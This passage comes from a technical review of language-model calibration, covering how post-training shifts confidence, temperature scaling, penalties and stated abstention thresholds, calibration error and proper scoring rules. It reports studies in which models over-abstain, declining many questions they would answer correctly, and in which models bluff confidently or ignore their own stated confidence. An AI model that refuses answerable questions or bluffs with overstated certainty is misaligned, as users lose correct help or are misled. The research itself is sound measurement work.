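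The mathematics of DPO suggests why. Let Δ measure how far training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and let β be a positive constant. The loss on the pair is ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)), which is 0.127 when βΔ is 2, 0.018 when it is 4 and 0.002 when it is 6. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so if a pair is always judged the same way, widening the gap always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues argue that a model with no knowledge of the fact in question can widen the gap only by becoming more certain. This can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning did much better in the comparison on Qwen3-4B, even though log loss on a single example answer also keeps falling as the answer's probability approaches 1.

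Huang and colleagues tested their account by putting a ceiling on the gap, setting it lower where the model started out more uncertain. They trained Mistral-7B with and without the ceiling for ten passes over the same preference data. With ordinary DPO, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the ceiling, confident errors were at 1,559 after eight passes and accuracy held at 47.6%. This is good evidence that letting the gap widen without limit can cause overconfidence in prolonged training. After a single pass, however, the ceiling reduced confident errors by only 2.4%. Calibration also deteriorated despite the ceiling, with expected calibration error rising from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes.

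Raters' preference for confident answers may add to the effect. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to this preference, citing earlier work on sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), but they don't test it. Naboulsi's preference model was biased towards citations, not directly towards high stated confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* shows that calibration can get worse even without a preference for confidence. Its rejected replies were randomly chosen wrong labels on some tasks and empty text on others, so no rater had preferred a confident reply to a hedged one. Raters' preferences may affect tone and stated percentages more than token probabilities.

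Supervised fine-tuning can also do harm. In Tülu 3, confident errors quadrupled at that stage. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung, 2026) compared twelve ways of computing confidence on six models and three datasets, using a scale where 0 means that confidence ranks answers no better than chance and 1 means that it ranks them perfectly. One extra pass over the training data during fine-tuning could lower the score by as much as 0.29. The best way of computing confidence could also change with the number of passes.

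### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The previous section's argument about guessing should apply most directly to correctness-only rewards, but the most careful comparison so far has a mixed result. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further in three ways on the same mathematics problems. One version imitated correct solutions written by a stronger model. Another received a correctness-only reward. The third wrote its own solutions while the stronger model supplied a target for each token, a method called on-policy distillation.

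Li and colleagues measured the model's confidence by how sharply its probability concentrated on a few possible next tokens. They measured this before the model began to reason, to see whether it predicted which problems the model would solve, and again over the finished solutions. They then compared a majority vote among all of a model's solutions with a vote among only the most confident 10%, which should be more accurate if confidence identifies good solutions.

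| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitating solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Correctness-only reward | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The correctness-only reward gave the worst confidence estimates before reasoning and the best afterwards. Before reasoning, the AUROC was 0.320, well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. Once it had finished, its confidence was the only one of the three that improved the vote after training. This model's confidence became informative only after it had committed to an approach. Under on-policy distillation, confidence was instead useful early in a solution and sometimes misleading later.

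This is controlled evidence that the training method matters, since the starting model and the problems were the same. It doesn't support a general claim that correctness-only rewards destroy information about confidence. It also concerns only discrimination, because Li and colleagues didn't check whether any of these confidence levels matched the rate of success. About half of the 5.4-point improvement in the vote came from the AIME 2025 competition problems alone.

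The evidence that reasoning training does harm comes more from tests of abstention. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer, such as a mathematics problem that leaves out a necessary quantity. Besides the average drop of 24%, Ravikumar reports that reasoning models did worse even in subjects their training had covered, and that letting them reason for longer made them worse still, because they used the extra text to fill in the missing context themselves.

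That failure is serious, but it doesn't show how well calibrated a model is, because a model can give realistic probabilities on questions that have answers and still fail to notice that a question has none. The paired models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared may also differ in their training data as well as in the reward. Yin and colleagues' experiment on unavailable tools is better controlled, because they ran the reinforcement learning themselves. However, they saw the same kind of failure when they prompted a model to reason, with no extra training, so the reward can't be the only cause.

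### What rescaling can repair

One reply is that post-training mostly makes a model's probabilities too extreme, and that anyone with access to them can correct this. The standard method is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) popularized. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two possible answers, setting T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so 90% confidence becomes 75%, and 99% becomes 91%. Researchers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers.

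Moon found strong support for this reply in the case of preference training. In four families of open models, including Tülu 3, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When Moon fitted a temperature at each stage, the difference almost vanished. The remaining change in calibration error was between −0.015 and +0.006, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.016. Preference training had exaggerated these models' confidence without making it much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

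Temperature scaling can't add information to a model's confidence scores. With two options it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, and with more options it can change that order only a little. Model D in the first section was 100% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time. At best, temperature scaling would put 80% on every answer, which would be calibrated but no more helpful in finding the errors. It also couldn't fix the reversed confidence that Li and colleagues found before reasoning. Those scores contain some information, since reversing their order would give an AUROC of 0.68, but changing the temperature can't reverse that order.

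It is less clear whether post-training removes information as well as calibration. Huang and colleagues report that agreement in meaning among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models but 0.51, close to chance, in post-trained ones. When they took questions that post-trained models had confidently answered wrong and sampled ten more answers to each, the models kept giving the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. This seems to contradict Moon, but Moon's comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning and uses multiple-choice questions, whereas Huang and colleagues start from pretraining and use open-ended ones. The loss could happen during fine-tuning, or only when the model has to produce the answer itself.

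Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies on a post-trained Llama 3 8B without retraining it. None removed more than 8.3% of the model's confident errors while keeping at least 97% of its right answers. Asking the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of its confident errors, but it also lost about a third of its right answers.

A correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Moon adjusted models' P(True) on TriviaQA, then used the result to decide which questions to answer in PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. With a correctness threshold of 75%, this scored worse than abstaining on every question. Adjusting on PopQA made the models too cautious on TriviaQA.

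Finally, rescaling changes a number that most users never see. A model that writes "September 10" with 99% confidence will still write that date after rescaling corrects the figure to 60%. The correction helps only if software uses the new figure to withhold the answer, or if the model learns to decline such questions.

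## Penalties for wrong answers and stated confidence thresholds

A model that declines questions, or software that withholds the model's answers, needs a cut-off, which is the minimum probability of being right that makes an answer worth giving. When only accuracy is scored, the cut-off is zero, because any guess might earn a point. Deducting points for wrong answers raises the cut-off, and larger penalties raise it further.

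### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This beats the 0 points for abstaining when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so answering pays only when p is above the correctness threshold:

t = L/(1 + L)

| Error penalty (L) | Correctness threshold (t) | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
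|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

A penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for wrong answers produces a confidence threshold of t. Answering when the probability of being correct, p, is below t loses (1 + L)(t − p) points on average, compared with abstaining. If p is 10 percentage points below the threshold, the average loss is 0.2 points at L = 1 and 1 point at L = 9, so slight overconfidence lowers the score much more when the penalty is heavy.

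The same rule works without negative marks. If every score is multiplied by 1 − t and then increased by t, a right answer still earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t. At t = 0.75, "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. The best behaviour is the same under both versions, but this one shrinks the score gaps between models, by a factor of ten at t = 0.9.

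A model's average score under the penalty version is its coverage multiplied by (a − t)/(1 − t), where a is the share of its given answers that are right. A model therefore beats one that always abstains only if a is above t. (Averaging such scores over many thresholds leads to the proper scoring rules of the next section.)

### Chow's rule and negative marking

Moon credits the rule to Chow, who showed in 1970 that answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold set by the penalties is an optimal way to decide which questions to decline. The rule treats each question separately, answering those with a positive expected score and declining those with a negative one, so no other policy based on the same probabilities can score higher on average. It also makes the fewest expected errors for the number of questions it answers, because swapping an answered question for a declined one would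 replace an answer with one less likely to be correct.

Exams for people have long penalised wrong answers, a practice called negative marking. Kalai and colleagues give examples of tests that do this or once did, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE.

Small penalties only remove the expected gain from blind guessing. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 on average. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 20%, so a student who can rule out even one option should guess.

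One argument for dropping such penalties is that they make scores depend on temperament. Suppose two students have the same knowledge and can each narrow 40 of these questions down to two options. The bold student guesses on all 40 and gains 15 points on average (20 right answers minus 20 quarter-points). The timid student leaves them blank and gains nothing. Without a penalty, both have a reason to guess, and this difference should disappear. Dropping the penalty suits an exam whose only purpose is to rank people by what they know, but it suits a language model less well because users receive the model's guesses.

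### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which, unlike a closed one, gives the model the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. In their preprint, they suggest that each question include an instruction to answer only if confidence is above t, the penalty for a mistake, and the score of zero for "I don't know". (The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2; its own formula gives 3.) The later *Nature* article uses the version in which abstaining earns t.

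Earlier research on hallucination also penalized errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that most of those tests didn't tell the model about the penalty. A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows why this matters. A model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of the questions, 70% on another 30 and 20% on the last 30. The table gives its expected total score under three fixed policies.

| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
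|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 30 | −40 | −250 |
| Answer above 50% | 59 | 48 | 26 | −40 |
| Answer above 90% | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

Each policy scores best under some penalties but not others, so hiding the penalty favours whichever developer happens to guess it. A model that adjusts to a stated penalty would get the best score in every column: 65, 48, 32 and 20. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage or adding up the probabilities of different phrasings.

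Kalai and colleagues also depart from earlier work by proposing stated thresholds for prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where a model that doubts its software patch could then decline to submit it. Most researchers had built the penalties into specialised hallucination tests.

### The four-model experiment

The *Nature* article tests open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, running each model on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with and without a consistency check on its answers. The GPT-5 results show that the choice of rubric can change whether such a check looks worthwhile.

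| GPT-5's score | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Closed rubric, accuracy | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Open rubric, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Open rubric, L = 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A developer looking only at closed-rubric accuracy would reject the check because it lowers accuracy by 7 points. Under an open rubric with a penalty of 1, the same check raises the score by 12 points. When the rubric has no penalty, the check makes almost no difference, so a developer could keep it without falling behind in comparisons based only on accuracy.

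The models did much worse under heavier penalties. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. As Moon notes, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But fewer than 75% of the answers they still gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

A negative score alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may be following the rule with bad confidence estimates, believing that its wrong answers are almost certainly right. Or it may have reasonable estimates and fail to act on them.

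### Do models act on their own confidence?

To tell these apart, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models' choices to answer or abstain matched their stated confidence. In their test, RiskEval, a model sees the scoring rule and then either answers with a confidence figure or abstains. They ran ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics of GSM8K. The penalties for wrong answers ranged from 0.1 to 100, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 9% to 99%.

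Abstention and stated confidence hardly changed over that range. Wang and colleagues then calculated what the results would have been if software had applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. The table shows four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold is at least 91%. Scores are points divided by 1 + L.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score from own decisions | Score with threshold applied by software |
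|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano mostly failed to follow its own confidence estimates. On average, it estimated about a 50% chance of being correct, yet it kept answering when it needed to be more than 90% sure. Qwen3-Next-Thinking's decisions missed the threshold by only 2.5 percentage points of confidence on average, but its stated confidence was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.82. Following its stated confidence more closely would have helped, but it would still have given many wrong answers.

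Wang and colleagues emphasise that applying the threshold afterwards in software improved every model's score, but all ten scores stayed below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were right far more often, nine of the ten had positive scores averaged over all penalties, and the software threshold added 0.02 to 0.11 points to those nine scores.

RiskEval's prompt states the penalty but leaves the model to work out the confidence threshold. A model might fail only because it gets that step wrong, although telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's internal probability may fit its decisions better than the confidence it states.

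Other evidence suggests that confidence does influence abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. Adding the calibrated measure to stated confidence also improved the prediction. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4).

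These findings are compatible with RiskEval, because a model's confidence can affect which questions it declines even if the penalty and stated threshold have little effect on how many. In an example Moon cites from Kumaran and colleagues, models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

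Moon sets out three requirements for a model to follow a stated threshold and gain from it:

- Abstaining must be an available reply.
- The model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

A prompt that meets only the requirement about available replies can make models abstain often, which is easily mistaken for obedience to the threshold. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training in each of four model families. Moon used short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, and the open rubric used the wording of Kalai and colleagues. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain".

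| Share of questions declined | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, rubric alone | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, with the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), rubric alone | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4, with the added line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds.

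A rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, but that can't be the whole explanation. Phi-4 and three other models declined only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Wording had far more influence than the threshold. At t = 0.75, the checkpoints declined 35% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. They declined 55% when told only that they could abstain, with no threshold.

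Moon also checked whether decisions on individual questions were consistent across thresholds. If a model's estimate of its chances of being right stays fixed, it shouldn't decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 but answer it at 0.9. Without the added line, the checkpoints were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and one was on 40%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold might change a model's estimate.

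With the added line, decisions were much more consistent, so those checkpoints could in principle have been following the rule while giving nearly every answer a less than even chance of being right. Such estimates would have been too pessimistic. Moon estimated the chances of a right answer from the models' P(True) scores, adjusted on questions with known answers. These estimates cleared the 0.5 threshold on 46% of the questions, and 71% of the answers to those questions were right.

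In another experiment, Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was right, so the model didn't have to estimate this, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, for example, a model should answer under a threshold of 0.5 and abstain under 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They averaged 0.182 when Moon posed the same choice without a question or an answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the version with an answer, but a higher threshold barely changed how often they declined real questions. A model that can apply a threshold to a stated probability therefore won't necessarily apply it to its own confidence.

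These are small open models, whereas the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold. Moon tested the final checkpoint of each family on a sample of newer SimpleQA questions. Like the frontier models, all of them scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75.

### Rewarding abstention

In Moon's prompts, abstaining earned points, but changing the number of points had little effect. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got a stronger response from GPT-5 mini by varying the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions over a much wider range. If a right answer earns α, a wrong answer loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right, p, is above (β + γ)/(α + β). Their usual values of α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.4 give a threshold of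 70%.

When a model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked it for its best guess anyway, so that they could count how many abstentions had prevented a wrong answer and how many had withheld a right one.

| Right, wrong, abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
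| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty for an error a hundred times as large barely changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour, although it should have declined to answer nearly everything. Offering 40 points for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still answered two thirds of the questions it would have got right, earning 1 point for each instead of 40. It evidently wasn't calculating expected scores. Moon suggests that models may respond more to whether abstaining is rewarded than to the size of the reward, which would reconcile the two studies.

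The full I-CALM prompt combines payoffs, a request for stated confidence, and five short principles about honesty and evidence. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions under this prompt and got 36% of those wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, so asking for it seems to prevent some needless abstention.

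Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention by 28.7% on average over the best alternative at equal coverage. They measure quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Results varied widely by model. Quality rose by 78% for Llama-3-8B and 16% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked better than asking the model to decide whether to answer.

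### Applying the threshold outside the model

If models don't apply thresholds reliably, software can apply them instead. Moon tested this by telling each model never to abstain, then releasing its answer only if the adjusted P(True) score was above t. Under this method, coverage has to fall as the threshold rises, and it fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Models using the "I abstain" line answered between 7% and 9% of questions at every threshold.

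The score improved clearly only at t = 0.5. On the scale where abstaining earns t, the external threshold beat constant abstention by 0.092 points and the added line beat it by 0.025. At t = 0.75, the margins were 0.012 and 0.008, too close to tell apart.

Even the clear result depended on adjusting the scores with labelled questions from the same test. In the failed transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA, the external threshold let through 29% of the answers at t = 0.75 and scored 0.071 below the added line. In the transfer from PopQA to TriviaQA, it scored 0.104 above the added line at t = 0.5. An external threshold therefore guarantees control over how often a model answers, but it improves the score only if the confidence scores it uses suit the questions being asked. It also needs an extra query for every answer.

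### Objections to penalties and thresholds

People who ask a chatbot for a date or a dosage don't include a scoring rule, and a model that does well under an open rubric could still bluff without one. In Moon's results, the final version of OLMo 3, one of the four families, declined 80% of questions under a rule with t = 0.5 but only 12% with no rule. A company could state a threshold for its users in the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model), as Kalai and colleagues allow, but Moon found that models are sensitive to wording, which makes this less dependable. An open-rubric score is better evidence of how a model responds to instructions about risk than of how it behaves by default, so a benchmark would have to test both.

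Choosing the penalty is also difficult. A wrong answer does more harm in a prescription than in a pub quiz, and Kalai and colleagues concede that it is impractical to match penalties to real harms, which depend on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them, and that one model may then be best at every threshold.

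The ranking of models can change with the penalty, even if every model follows the rule perfectly. Suppose one model is certain of 40 answers out of 100 and has no idea about the rest, while another has a 70% chance of being right on each of the 100. With no penalty, the second scores 70 and the first about 40. When a wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), both score 40. At L = 3, the second abstains on every question and scores 0, while the first still scores 40. Combining these results into a single leaderboard score requires choosing how much weight to give each threshold, and that choice can determine which model ranks first.

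Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" because it treats a date off by a day like one off by a century. It also gives no credit for a useful partial answer, such as naming the season when the exact birthday is uncertain. They defend it as an improvement on having only two categories.

Models can also abstain too often. When Zong and colleagues invited models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini's error rate among the answers it gave fell from 53% to 22%, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. Training can also cause this problem. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which models trained by reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could end up always abstaining.

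A penalty gives models a reason to answer when they are likely to be right, but the scoring scale affects how large the benefit of answering appears. In Moon's study, on the scale where abstaining scores t, a perfect selector that released only the right answers would have beaten always abstaining by 0.237 points at t = 0.5 and by 0.047 at t = 0.9. On the penalty scale, it would have led by about 0.47 at both thresholds. A leaderboard that gives credit for abstentions at a high threshold will therefore show little difference between an excellent model and one that always abstains, unless it also reports coverage.

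## Calibration error and proper scoring rules

When wrong answers are penalized, a model's confidence affects its score only through the choice to answer or abstain. If the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, an answer it is 76% sure of counts the same as one it is 99% sure of. Scores that use the stated confidence can separate these cases. Calibration error compares confidence with the success rate over many answers, while a proper scoring rule scores each answer separately and then averages the scores.

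### Expected calibration error

Let Z be the confidence a model states and Y the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The success rate among answers with confidence Z is E[Y | Z]. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines the expected calibration error (ECE) as the average distance between this success rate and the stated confidence, E[|E[Y | Z] − Z|]. A test rarely contains enough answers at each exact confidence level to measure this, so researchers group answers into ranges of confidence, or bins. They multiply each bin's share of the answers by the gap between its success rate and its average confidence, then add up the results.

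Here are 100 invented answers at five confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 15 points (underconfident) |
| 65% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points (overconfident) |
| 75% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 5 points (underconfident) |
| 85% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 15 points (overconfident) |
| 95% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 10 points (overconfident) |

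Each row holds a fifth of the answers, so the ECE is (15 + 5 + 5 + 15 + 10)/5 = 10 points, or 0.10.

That figure depends on the bins, even when the answers stay the same. With wider bins of 50–70%, 70–90% and 90–100%, the first has an average confidence of 60% and a success rate of 65%, because the underconfidence at 55% partly cancels the overconfidence at 65%. The second bin also has a gap of 5 points and the third has 10, so the ECE drops to 0.06. With a single bin, average confidence is 75% and 73 answers are right, which gives an ECE of 0.02. With unlimited data, binning can hide miscalibration but not exaggerate it, because the binned error never exceeds the true one (*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity*, 2022).

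With limited data, chance raises the estimate instead. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 50% confidence. It gets exactly five right only about a quarter of the time, and the average gap between its accuracy and its confidence is 12 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the average gap is 1.3 points. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling, and a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive error.

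Narrow bins therefore hide less miscalibration but make the estimate noisier. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the combined bias for bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of answers, and found the number of bins that makes those limits tightest. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) suggests reading the E in ECE as "estimated" and warns that a biased estimate can lead researchers to choose the wrong model or correction.

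### Measures that don't need bins

Some alternatives estimate the same quantity differently. Kernel smoothing avoids hard edges between bins by estimating the success rate at each confidence level from all the answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. *V-ECE* (2026) builds on the fact that knowing whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level is enough to compute the ordinary ECE. Averaging the signed gaps then gives the exact value, without an accurate estimate of the success rate at each level.

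But no method works in every case. If one answer has a confidence of 71.3% and the next 71.4%, there may be only one outcome at each level, too few to estimate the success rate there reliably. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of the squared version of ECE is reliable without some assumption about the data, for example that success rates change gradually with confidence.

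Other researchers measure a different quantity, because the exact ECE can jump after a tiny change in confidence. A model that states 50% confidence on every answer and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0. If its confidence moves to 50.1% on the right answers and 49.9% on the wrong ones, its ECE rises to 0.499, because every answer at 50.1% is right and every answer at 49.9% is wrong.

The distance from calibration avoids this jump. It is the smallest average change to a model's confidence figures that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.001, because moving every figure back to 50% would be enough.

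Smooth calibration error is easier to compute. It subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies the difference by a weight between −1 and 1, and averages the results. The weights can change by at most 0.01 per percentage point of confidence, and the error is the largest average that any such weights can produce. In the example, the weights at 49.9% and 50.1% can differ by at most 0.002, so the error is about 0.0005.

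These measures avoid the dependence on bins and the sudden jumps, but a model can still score perfectly by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model A in the first section did.

### The counterexamples to Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced the benchmark of the same name, which asks models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The paper reports a root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. For the 100 invented answers above, this gives 0.11 instead of 0.10, because large gaps count for more. *AssertBench* (2025) describes a similar calculation that sorts the answers by confidence and then cuts the list into groups of 50. In groups of that size, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model with a 50% success rate an error of about 7 percentage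 points.

Kalai and colleagues give two counterexamples to the paper's view that high calibration error is a sign of hallucination. The first is the model described earlier, which is always wrong and states 0% confidence, so it gets a perfect calibration error of 0. The second also states 0% confidence but answers every question correctly. It never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100%, the worst possible.

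Both models are artificial, and calibration error, as defined, measures them correctly. The first model's warnings are accurate, and the second would lead users to discard correct answers. The counterexamples show that calibration error can't replace a count of false answers.

Real models on this benchmark have mostly combined low accuracy with high confidence, where calibration error and hallucination go together. The data company Scale, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark, published these results for OpenAI's reasoning models in April 2025:

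| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

The calibration errors are close to average confidence minus accuracy. They are a point or two smaller than that difference, which should be impossible, so Scale may not have calculated all three columns from the same answers. Between o1 and o3, average confidence fell by 38 points and accuracy rose by 12. Most of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence, but about a quarter came from getting more answers right. The figures don't show whether o3 also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

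A more accurate model can have a larger calibration error. According to Scale's results for 1 May 2026, as given in Wikipedia's article on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 51%, about what it would get by stating 97% confidence in every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate, at 44%, but had a calibration error of 38%.

### Proper scoring rules

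A scoring rule gives each answer a score based on its stated confidence and whether it is right. The rule is proper if a model that believes its answer has probability p of being right gets the best expected score by stating p. It is strictly proper if every other figure gives a worse expected score. Damani and colleagues list three strictly proper rules. With q as the stated confidence and lower scores as better:

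- The Brier score is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one.
- The logarithmic score is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.
- The spherical score is −q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −(1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one.

A short calculation proves that the Brier score is proper. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

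If a model believes its answer has probability p of being correct but states q, its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so honestly stating p gives the lowest expected score. If p is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

Some reasonable-looking scores do not reward honest confidence. One example is the absolute difference between stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model's chance of being right is p = 0.7, its expected score is 0.42 if it honestly states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. This score rewards claiming certainty whenever p is above one half.

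The three proper rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. The table adds 1 to the spherical score, which doesn't affect the incentives, so that 0 is the best result in every column.

| Answer | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 60% | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.168 |
| Right at 99% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.00005 |
| Wrong at 60% | 0.360 | 0.916 | 0.445 |
| Wrong at 99% | 0.980 | 4.605 | 0.990 |
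| Wrong at 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.908 | 0.999 |

The Brier score penalizes an error at 99% confidence 2.7 times as heavily as one at 60%, and the logarithmic score penalizes it five times as heavily. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a single wrong answer at 100% confidence would give a model an infinitely bad average. The Brier and spherical scores barely distinguish 99% confidence from 99.9%, which matters if a user relies on the model for decisions where one error in a hundred is too many.

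### What a Brier score is made of

A model can improve its Brier score by becoming better calibrated, by separating right answers from wrong ones more clearly, or just by getting more (or very few) answers right. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these effects. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let n be a group's share of all answers, q its confidence and a its success rate. With A as the success rate over all answers:

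Brier score = Σ n(q − a)² − Σ n(a − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first term is calibration error with the gaps squared, so lower is better. The second is resolution, or how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate. The formula subtracts it because groups with very different success rates help people decide which answers to trust. The third is base uncertainty, the score a model would get by always stating its average accuracy. It is highest, at 0.25, when half of the answers are right. The formula is exact if all answers in a group have the same stated confidence, but wider bins introduce small extra terms.

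Applied to the four models in the first section, it gives:

| Model | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
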